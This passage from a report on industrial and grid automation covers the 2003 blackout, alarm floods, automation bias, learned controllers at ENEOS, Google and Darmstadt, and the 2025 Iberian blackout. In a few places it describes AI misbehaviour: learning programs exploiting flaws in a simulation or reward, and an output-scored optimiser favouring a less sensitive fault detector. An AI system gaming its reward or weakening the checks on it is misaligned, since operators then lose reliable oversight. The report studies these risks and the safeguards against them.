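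Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44 percent. AEP, a neighbouring company, had phoned FirstEnergy's operators at 14:32 about a brief trip on the line that later became the third to fail. It phoned again at 15:19, and the operators replied that they had received no alarms and saw no problem.

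The regional coordinator, MISO, which was the next level of authority, also lacked information. Its computer model should have warned of dangerous combinations of failures, but an analyst had switched off the model's automatic runs to fix an error and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. After someone noticed, the model still did not work for about another hour because its data did not show that a line in southern Ohio was out.

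FirstEnergy's operators began to understand the situation at about 15:45, an hour and a half after the last alarm. By then the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that. The operators had the authority to do it but didn't try. At 16:06 another major line failed, and the outage spread across the region.

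At 15:35 AEP asked its own coordinator to arrange a cut in power transfers to relieve the line it had phoned about. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line failed six minutes after the request. Investigators also found that the cut would have done little to relieve the line. No one could have calculated the time left from the line's rating, because the line failed when it touched a tree.

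A heartbeat signal could have revealed the alarm failure within minutes. The alarm software would send a short message every minute, and a separate device would sound if one failed to arrive. But better software would not have been enough. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, traced the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and did not count the failed alarm processor or the trees as causes in their own right.

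### Alarm floods

Control rooms are more likely to have too many alarms than none. The US standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response. Siemens concludes from this that there should be no alarm when the operator doesn't need to do anything.

Engineers usually judge alarm systems by ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The table gives some of the benchmarks that the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes from both.

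| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1 percent | More than 2.5 percent |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when alarms come faster than the operator can deal with them, for example at more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. At that pace, thirty alarms would take five hours.

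According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple, but not for many ten-minute periods in a row. The magazine also says that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. If they arrived evenly, two thousand a day would be about 14 every ten minutes, which is a permanent alarm flood.

The targets are achievable, though many plants have missed them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target for normal operation, and another quarter had between one and two alarms in ten minutes. These results are more than twenty years old, and EEMUA has since revised its guide, most recently in the fourth edition of *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre took its figures from the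 previous edition and warns that they suit large process plants with central control rooms, so smaller plants and other industries may need their own.

An escalation request from the optimiser is likely to arrive during an alarm flood, because the disturbance that pushes the optimiser out of its envelope also sets off alarms on pumps, tanks and valves. If the request looks like any other alarm, the operator may not open it in time. It should have its own place on the screen and a high priority, which the benchmarks reserve for about 5 percent of alarms.

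### The case against relying on people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. Between emergencies the operator mostly watches, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Operators also lose practice at running the plant by hand. If an optimiser hands back control twice a year and five operators share the shifts, each of them takes over, on average, about once every two and a half years.

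More reliable automation makes this worse, because the operator gets even less practice before it fails. The operator may also have lost track of what the plant was doing, and then has to work that out in the time left before a constraint is violated.

In advisory mode, operators face a different risk called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which decision software made people over-reliant and complacent and weakened their judgement, even when they kept formal authority. The paper's own examples are judges, doctors and caseworkers, who have more time than control-room operators and don't face alarm floods.

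Grid engineers have similar concerns. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from a working group of the international power systems association CIGRE, opens with a warning from financial markets, where the wide use of AI has raised fears of over-reliance and a shrinking role for human judgement. It adds that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. This concern is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement of lost skill in control rooms.

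Approval without scrutiny is hard to detect from records. Suppose an optimiser makes 300 proposals a week and 297 are good. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees with a careful reviewer on 99 percent of them. They differ only on the three bad proposals. The company's records show that a person approved every action, and it may not learn which three were bad until something breaks.

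### What happened when operators had AI support

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested operators on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study analysed results from 87 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these plus AI support that detected the fault early, explained the likely consequences and listed the recovery steps.

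Each volunteer faced three faults. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup. The third was a cooling fault that caused an alarm flood. The operator couldn't repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague on site was assumed to have fixed it.

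During the two simpler faults, operators with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. When the nitrogen supply failed, the consequences were also less serious for the group with AI support. During the alarm flood, operators with AI support acknowledged more alarms, but their error rate and the consequences did not differ significantly from the other group's. Amazu and colleagues take this as a warning against relying too heavily on such software in complex situations.

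Alarm filtering, by contrast, made little difference to the simpler faults but was associated with fewer errors during the flood (*p* = 0.034). This result could be due to chance, because the study made more than ninety comparisons, and about five would fall below the usual 0.05 cut-off even if none of the aids had any effect. The study also had only 21 to 23 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of the AI support in the flood.

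The volunteers were not experienced operators, and they knew something was about to happen. An operator on a quiet night shift, after months without a fault, would probably do worse. The comparison also measured how much the AI helped, not whether operators noticed when it was wrong, which is the harder test of automation bias.

### Drills, better referrals and safe defaults

Drills address the loss of skill most directly. FirstEnergy's operators lacked adequate training for emergencies, and although they had the authority to disconnect customers, they very rarely had occasion to use it. An operator who has rehearsed that decision every few months is more likely to make it in time. The monthly day on the old rules can give staff practice as well as test the fallback. Simulator sessions should include cases where the optimiser's advice is wrong and cases where the alarms have failed, since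 both are rare in ordinary operation.

Companies can also refer fewer decisions to reviewers and make each one easier to judge. One message that names the probable cause is more useful than twenty alarms about its effects, provided that the operator can still see the readings behind it. A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known bad proposals to the queue and blocking them from reaching the plant. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the company can estimate that review stops roughly 60 percent of errors and use that figure in the review rule instead of a guess.

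Replacing an inattentive reviewer with a second AI model doesn't necessarily help. In one set of tests, Vyas and Mercangöz used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to propose actions for the acetone plant. Of the 20 scenarios, 13 ended in a plant stop when nothing checked the proposals, 15 when a language model judged them, and 7 when fixed rules checked matters such as the agent's authority and the operating procedures. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the judge did harm, but it was clearly less effective than the rules.

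Automatic safe defaults protect the system when nobody answers an alert, or when the person who answers doesn't know what to do. In 2003, some North American grids had equipment that automatically disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low. Northern Ohio had little such equipment, so its last defence against a voltage collapse depended on operators who didn't know their lines had gone out of service.

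A safe default can still be expensive. Vyas and Mercangöz put the loss from leaving all 20 scenarios to the plant's automatic systems at $399,000, about $20,000 per scenario. With three of the four language models they tested, agents whose actions passed through a check reduced plant stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. The agents could not bypass the plant's protective logic, so it could still stop the plant if they chose badly.

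These savings come from a simulation with assumed prices. The checks that predicted an action's effects used the same model as the simulated plant, so they had none of the modelling errors they would have in a real plant. The results also don't show whether trained operators would have done better than the agents. But they suggest that a company can use the time before an automatic stop to attempt a recovery, as long as the stop doesn't depend on the attempt succeeding.

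## Production lines and process plants

On many production lines an automatic stop is the normal response to a fault, because a stopped line rarely hurts anyone. Toyota calls the principle jidoka, which it translates as "automation with a human touch". A machine or worker that detects something abnormal stops the work, and people look for the cause before restarting it. The company traces the idea to Sakichi Toyoda, its founder's father, who built a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. This let one person look after many looms without watching each of them.

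### From signal to stop

Workers on an assembly line signal a fault with the andon cord, which many plants have replaced with a button. The andon is the board or lamp that shows which station needs help. The usual sequence is:

1. A worker sees a fault and pulls the cord. The lamp lights and a chime sounds, but the car keeps moving.
2. The team leader comes to the station and has until the car reaches the end of it, often less than a minute, to judge the problem.
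3. If the leader can solve it in that time, a second pull cancels the signal.
4. If nobody cancels the signal, the line stops.
5. The team fixes the fault, restarts the line and looks for the cause.

A machine with its own sensor can skip the first four steps and stop at once. In both cases the line stops unless a person decides otherwise, so a fault can't get through just because a busy team leader doesn't answer.

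Stopping a line reduces output, while keeping it running passes defects downstream. Suppose a line completes a car every minute, and each car it fails to build costs 2,000 euros in profit. A drill has slipped and is putting a hole in the wrong place on every car. Stopping for three minutes to correct it costs 6,000 euros. If the line keeps running, inspectors find the fault 40 cars later, and repairs cost 12,000 euros at 300 euros per car. A single scratched panel, however, costs 300 euros to repair, which is less than the cost of a ten-second stop. The worker often can't tell which kind of fault it is, and the interval between the pull and the stop gives the team leader time to find out.

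This calculation leaves out Toyota's main reason for accepting stops, which is that each stop forces people to deal with the cause and so should reduce later stops. The calculation also suggests why an optimiser shouldn't control the stop. An optimiser scored on output would score higher with a less sensitive fault detector, at least until the repair costs appeared.

### When one station's gain is the next one's loss

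Scheduling optimisers assign jobs to machines and set the order in which they run. Quality optimisers adjust settings such as oven temperature or welding current to reduce defects. Either can improve performance at its own station while making the line as a whole perform worse.

For example, a press might make left-hand and right-hand door parts at 60 an hour and need half an hour to change from one to the other. It averages 48 parts an hour with two-hour runs and 53 with four-hour runs, because longer runs mean less time changing over. An optimiser that maximises the press's output will therefore choose the longer runs. The station that fits right-hand parts uses 24 an hour and has 80 in its rack when the press switches to left-hand parts. The next right-hand part arrives five hours later, after a changeover, a four-hour run and another changeover. Although the press's average output is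 11 percent higher, the station runs out of parts after three hours and twenty minutes, waits an hour and forty minutes for more, and loses 40 doors.

The engineer can prevent this with a constraint that limits each left-hand run to two hours and twenty minutes. A run of that length, plus the two changeovers, ends just as the rack runs out. Scoring the optimiser on finished doors is a better solution, but the optimiser then needs a model of both stations.

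A quality optimiser can do similar damage by slowing a station down. Suppose the slowest station on a line takes 62 seconds per part, and an optimiser lengthens the curing time at another station from 60 to 65 seconds, which cuts its defect rate from 2 to 1 percent. The line now runs at the pace of the curing station, and its output of good parts falls from about 57 to 55 an hour. The slower pace may still be worthwhile if the defect is dangerous, but an optimiser that measures only defects can't weigh them against lost output.

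Carmakers have long known about such conflicts. Renault supplied the problem for a 2005 competition run by ROADEF, the French operations research society. A paint shop saves solvent by painting cars of the same colour one after another, while the assembly line needs cars with time-consuming options, such as sunroofs, spread out. The competition set a hard limit on how many cars in a row could have the same colour and treated the spacing of options as a soft constraint.

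Most learning programs train on a simulated production line. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), which presents a test environment for multi-stage industrial processes, warns that these programs may exploit unforeseen features of the simulation or the reward. For example, if the simulated press never jams, a program may learn a schedule that leaves no slack for jams.

A well-known recent failure of an automated line involved conventional automation, not an optimiser. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 but did not reach that rate until the end of June 2018. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had automated too much and had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts because it did not work. Tesla also had trouble making battery modules, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the conveyors caused. The case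 does show how one unreliable section can hold back a line whose other stations work.

### The ENEOS distillation column

The most complete public account of a learned optimiser in a process plant comes from Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in August 2020. A distillation column there uses steam and waste heat from other processes to separate butadiene from substances with similar boiling points.

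Operators at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant had to keep the liquid in a column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. The waste heat supply varied, and rain or a sudden temperature change could upset the column. Conventional controllers had not handled these changes well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose this column for reinforcement learning because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

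The control company Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement learning program it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The program trained on a simulator of the plant and needed only about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers then tested it against past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred, and against live data. The checks also included approval by veteran operators (Yokogawa, 2022). If the engineers could not explain what the program did, or its energy benefit was unclear, they sent it back for more training.

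For the next six months the program ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The companies then closed the loop, so the program's outputs went directly to the control system. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited what the program could do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the program off and return to conventional control. The companies had also planned how to respond if the program malfunctioned.

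The closed-loop test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when the plant shut down for annual maintenance. Control Global reports no manual takeovers and no product outside specification. The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for about a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, before ENEOS formally adopted the program. Sakura said in 2026 that the program had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

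The absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A worker can pull an andon cord without asking first. The project team also had a reason to leave the AI running, since the test would count as a success only if the program stayed in control for at least 30 days. The operators' worries turned out to be unfounded, but a right to stop the optimiser offers little protection if the people on shift feel they need permission to use it.

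The companies report that the program cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's whole steam consumption. Yokogawa gives no tonnage, so the saving is hard to value.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on which model produced the results. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If so, the 35-day test and the year that followed used different models, and the claim of robustness is weaker.

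All these figures come from ENEOS and Yokogawa. Yokogawa sells the program as a service and sponsored Control Global's article, and a Japanese ministry subsidised the original test. The four years of use are better evidence than the percentages, because a company has little reason to keep a troublesome controller on a production column for that long.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process, the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced several cooperating programs in three phases and again relied on the plant's existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less electricity. These are also company figures, and a detailed evaluation was still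 under way when Hydrocarbon Engineering reported this.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's account of its cooling controller dates from 2018, but few companies have described their safeguards as fully. Gamble and Gao list eight.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the program has low confidence | Before an action |
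| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' limits, then against the local control system's own limits | Before an action |
| Constant communication | Keeps the program, which runs in the cloud, in contact with the cooling equipment | All the time |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for breaches of the safety constraints | All the time |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system into a neutral state | After a breach |
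| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes in the equipment | During a failover |
| Rules as backup | Run the cooling without the program | After the program is withdrawn |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any action by the program | At any time |

The local half of the two-layer verification comes closest to an independent check, because it runs in the data centre's own control system and the cloud program can't bypass it. The uncertainty estimate is part of the optimiser and can share its errors.

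Google planned to widen the program's deliberately narrow operating envelope as the technology matured. Savings rose from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to data, since the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They measured savings by comparing the energy needed for each unit of cooling with the site's past performance. The season may also have contributed, because their graph starts in September 2017 and only the later figures include a winter. One operator praised the program for learning to use winter conditions to make unusually cold water. Gamble and Gao mention no adjustment for the weather, so the rise can't be credited to learning alone.

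Later publications have made Google's earlier results look less certain. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2018 study criticised the company's 2016 claim of a 40 percent saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The chiller trial with Trane, the most detailed later work involving Google, found savings of 9 and 13 percent. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that supply fans used 20 percent less energy and water use fell by 4 percent in one pilot region. Fans are only one part of a cooling system, so the 20 percent figure can't be compared with Google's 30 percent.

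*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent report. It describes a 2024 trial in which a program controlled air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The program had learned from the site's records, without a simulator. The operator at first let it control four of the eleven units in a room, then six, and then all eleven after the earlier tests had gone well. Over more than 2,000 hours, the cooling used 14 to 21 percent less energy per unit of server consumption than it did under the conventional controllers, and the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limits.

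The 21 percent saving covers only the air-cooling units. The program tended to slow the fans and open the chilled-water valves slightly wider, and chilling that water takes energy elsewhere in the building. Zhan and colleagues expect this extra energy to be marginal, but their figure excludes it. The figure also compares a single day in November with two days in May. A pair of consecutive 14-day tests on four units gives firmer evidence, with the units using less energy under the program at every server load.

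Zhan and colleagues tested rival methods on a small rig with 22 servers, where overheating would do less harm than in a company's main server room. Two of the learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

### What successful cases can't show

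Companies rarely have a reason to publish a failed trial, so nobody knows how many plants have tried a learned optimiser and gone back to their old controllers. If 20 plants each ran a trial with a one in ten chance of success, two would succeed on average. If only those two issued press releases, the public record would show no failures.

A record without failures is also limited evidence of reliability. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for safety tests, 35 days without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that failures happen less than once in about 12 days. Four years without one lower that limit to once in 16 months, if the model and the plant stay the same. That may be enough for a distillation column protected by interlocks, but it falls far short of the targets for preventing serious accidents.

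The successes also can't show how much the safeguards contributed, because ENEOS and Google used them throughout and neither has published how often a limit blocked an action or a fallback took over. The optimiser may have been safe without the limits if they never acted, but the plant may have depended on them to keep running if they acted every day.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Although the program had trained on a simulator calibrated with the factory's own data, it performed worse on the real equipment than in simulation.

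| | Old rules, simulated | Program, simulated | Old rules, real | Program, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

In simulation, the program cut costs by 18 percent. In the factory, costs were about 4 percent higher than under the old rules, and the program supplied cooler water. It left one of the engines off throughout and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, without taking advantage of changes in electricity prices. Three days are too few to settle which controller was better, especially as the two tests started from different conditions. The simulator had matched measured gas and electricity use to within about 6 percent, but that accuracy was not enough to predict how the program would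 perform.

If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85°C during production, the factory went back to the old rules until the temperature returned to that range. This fallback protected the equipment, but the target for the water supply was 70°C, and the program could miss that by several degrees without leaving the permitted range. To detect a controller that was safe but worse than the old rules, the factory would also have needed a threshold for cost or supply temperature, measured against those rules.

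## Energy grids

The research factory in Darmstadt had a heat store and a buffer tank, which gave its controller some time to correct a mistake. An electricity grid allows much less time. Apart from batteries and reservoirs, it stores only the energy in its spinning generators, which lasts for seconds, so power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they produce too much, it rises.

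Operators can't freely choose the route power takes. Current divides among the available lines according to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. A change at one power station therefore alters the flow on lines that other companies run, sometimes in other countries. Because a grid can't simply stop, whatever replaces a failed optimiser has to keep supply and demand in balance as soon as it takes over.

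### Limits on a grid

Grid operators work within three kinds of physical limit. Thermal limits cap the current through a line or transformer, because current heats the metal. Equipment often has a higher emergency rating for short periods. Voltage has to stay within a band, since low voltage can stall motors and high voltage can damage insulation. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the harmonised European range for a 400 kV network is 380 to 420 kV. Frequency has to stay close to 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, or generators disconnect to avoid damage.

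Equipment can fail at any time, so the N-1 rule requires the grid to be able to lose any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without exceeding these limits or starting a chain of further failures.

Suppose a city uses 900 MW. Two lines, A and B, bring in power from outside, and several small power stations in the city can supply up to 400 MW. Each line can carry 500 MW continuously and 600 MW for half an hour. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so it carries two-thirds of the imported power.

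An optimiser that checked only the present flows would import 750 MW, with 500 MW on line A and 250 MW on line B. It couldn't use the lines' combined rating of 1,000 MW, because line A would be overloaded while line B still had spare capacity. Importing 750 MW breaks no limit, but if line A failed, all 750 MW would shift to line B, which can't carry that much even briefly. Line B would then disconnect too, leaving the city with the 150 MW its own power stations were producing.

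The N-1 rule caps the import at 600 MW. If either line fails, the other can carry 600 MW for half an hour, long enough for local stations to raise their output from 300 to 400 MW and reduce the line's load to 500 MW. If local power costs 40 euros more per megawatt-hour than imported power, the cap costs 6,000 euros an hour, because local stations have to produce 150 MW more than they would without it. An optimiser that minimises cost will therefore import as much as the limit allows. It has to simulate each failure to find that limit, because meter readings don't show it, and a real grid has thousands of elements.

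In North America, the 600 MW cap would be a system operating limit, the value that satisfies the strictest of the thermal, voltage and stability requirements. If exceeding such a limit could affect more than the local area, through instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or a cascade of outages, it is also an interconnection reliability operating limit. Each limit of this kind is a risk threshold with a maximum correction time, which may not be longer than 30 minutes. If the maximum is 20 minutes and the power stations need 25 to change their output, the operator has to disconnect customers instead.

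### What optimisers do on grids

The table lists the main uses of optimisers on grids.

| Task | What the software decides | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Market dispatch | How much each power station produces, every few minutes | Acts, under supervision |
| Battery trading | When a battery charges and at what price it sells | Often acts |
| Voltage control | How much a generator raises or lowers the local voltage | Fixed local controllers act; learned control is mostly experimental |
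| Topology | Which lines or breakers to switch to relieve an overload | Advises |
| Home devices | When cars charge and heat pumps run | Often acts, within the customer's settings |

The explicit constraints in market dispatch don't protect it from bad data. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from incorrect inputs to the dispatch calculation. Its existing checks were slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

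Battery owners and the companies that coordinate home devices run their own software, so the grid operator mostly sees its effects. ERCOT has suggested using machine learning to predict when batteries will charge, and to detect customers' own generators and batteries from drops in a substation's demand when prices rise. It lists voltage control, congested lines and car charging among the possible uses for reinforcement learning. Topology programs like those in the Grid2Op shield experiment have mostly run on simulated grids.

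PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states, has been cautious about letting AI make decisions. During a severe windstorm in 2022, it ordered the utility AEP to disconnect customers before overloads could spread. PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one failure and one constraint at a time, but 16 pieces of transmission equipment were out of service and several constraints applied at once. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect and uses machine learning to suggest where. The method passed its tests, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operator would probably still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

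PJM also decided that people should determine whether an outage request involves switching on new equipment. It had tested a machine-learning program for this task and found a workable algorithm, but the text of each request needed too much preparation.

Walter and colleagues also found it hard to set a threshold for withdrawing a model. Early in the pandemic, between March and May 2020, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 percent, and models trained on earlier demand no longer fitted. A sudden change like this is easy to notice, but with slower changes it is unclear when to retrain the model or return to a backup.

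### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the loss of data-centre demand in Virginia in 2024 arose mainly from conventional controls and fixed protection settings. No AI optimiser caused either disturbance, but both show what happens when many automatic limits act on the same grid.

More than 50 million people lost power in a blackout across Spain and Portugal. It was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first there in which excessive voltage drove the collapse, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

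Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line carrying little current produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltages tend to rise on a lightly loaded grid.

The sequence below combines the panel's briefing with Power Magazine's account of the full report.

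| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them, which raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
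| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

The operators had responded to the oscillations by switching on extra lines and reducing exports to France, following a protocol the two countries shared. These measures worked as intended, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that established procedures can have unintended effects as a grid changes.

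Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW will absorb only 10 units at 50 MW. This drop in absorption raises the voltage, whereas a plant that responded to voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage for the plants still running and made them more likely to disconnect too.

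Spain could have lowered the voltage with its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they were only about 58 percent connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Staff had to decide on each reactor and reconnect it by hand, but only 57 seconds passed between the start of the final voltage rise and the first major disconnection. Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds later. Under the time test for escalation, an automatic controller should have handled the reactors.

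As a last line of defence, both countries had equipment that automatically disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. The equipment worked as designed, but this was a different emergency and it couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also takes load off the lines, which tends to push the voltage up.

### What the expert panel found

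The panel found that several weaknesses had combined to cause the collapse, and that ineffective voltage control was the central one. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the grid collapsed because solar plants had replaced such machines.

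Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, whereas Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection was at most 5 kV and could be zero. Some plants also had protection set to disconnect them below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

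One reading from the main network can be misleading. At the first disconnection, an operator watching only the 400 kV network would have seen nothing wrong at the Granada transformer. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, gives the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side as 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The protection that acted was on the 220 kV side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

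Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says that the first disconnections happened on networks it doesn't run, while the voltage on its own network was within limits. It has an interest in saying so, but the Granada reading supports the claim. The later readings are less favourable. Before the plants near Badajoz disconnected, the voltage at their connection to the grid was 434.0 kV, which is 1 kV below Spain's limit but well above 420 kV. The voltage on Red Eléctrica's network could therefore be within limits while the grid was close to collapse.

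Generators were also at fault. Several large conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control the voltage, supplied the expected reactive power less than 75 percent of the time and faced no financial penalty. Renewable plants could have helped too. Spain had required them for many years to be capable of controlling voltage but had not used the capability (EPRI, 2025). UKERC says the operator had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a rule change.

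In July 2021 the Iberian grid separated from the rest of Europe. The investigation report published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, found that a grid can reach the limits of stable operation even when every security check is done correctly and on time. It also warned that small generators that didn't comply with the technical rules could cause breaches nobody could control.

Security checks on the morning of the 2025 blackout showed no problem. A generating unit in Andalusia was unavailable, and the operator concluded that it didn't need to be replaced for the rest of the day. An ordinary N-1 check simulates the loss of one component, and it will miss a cascade unless it also models how every other plant's protection will react to that loss.

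The panel could not establish why about 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected before the first major event, and investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies. The panel did not assign legal liability. It included experts from both affected operators, but its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary.

### The loss of data-centre demand in July 2024

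A grid can also lose demand too quickly. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States, causing a short circuit. The protection correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, but the grid then lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the event but does not name the location; PJM identifies it as the Dominion zone, the utility's area centred on Virginia.

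Many short circuits clear by themselves, for example when a branch falls off a line, so automatic equipment tries to switch the line back on. On this line, it tried three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so every attempt reconnected the short circuit. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, so there were six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Each lasted 66 milliseconds or less and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

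Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly when the voltage dips. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, which takes only milliseconds after faults like these. However, many sites also had a control that counted dips. After a set number of dips within a set time, typically three within one minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this approach "3 strikes you're out".

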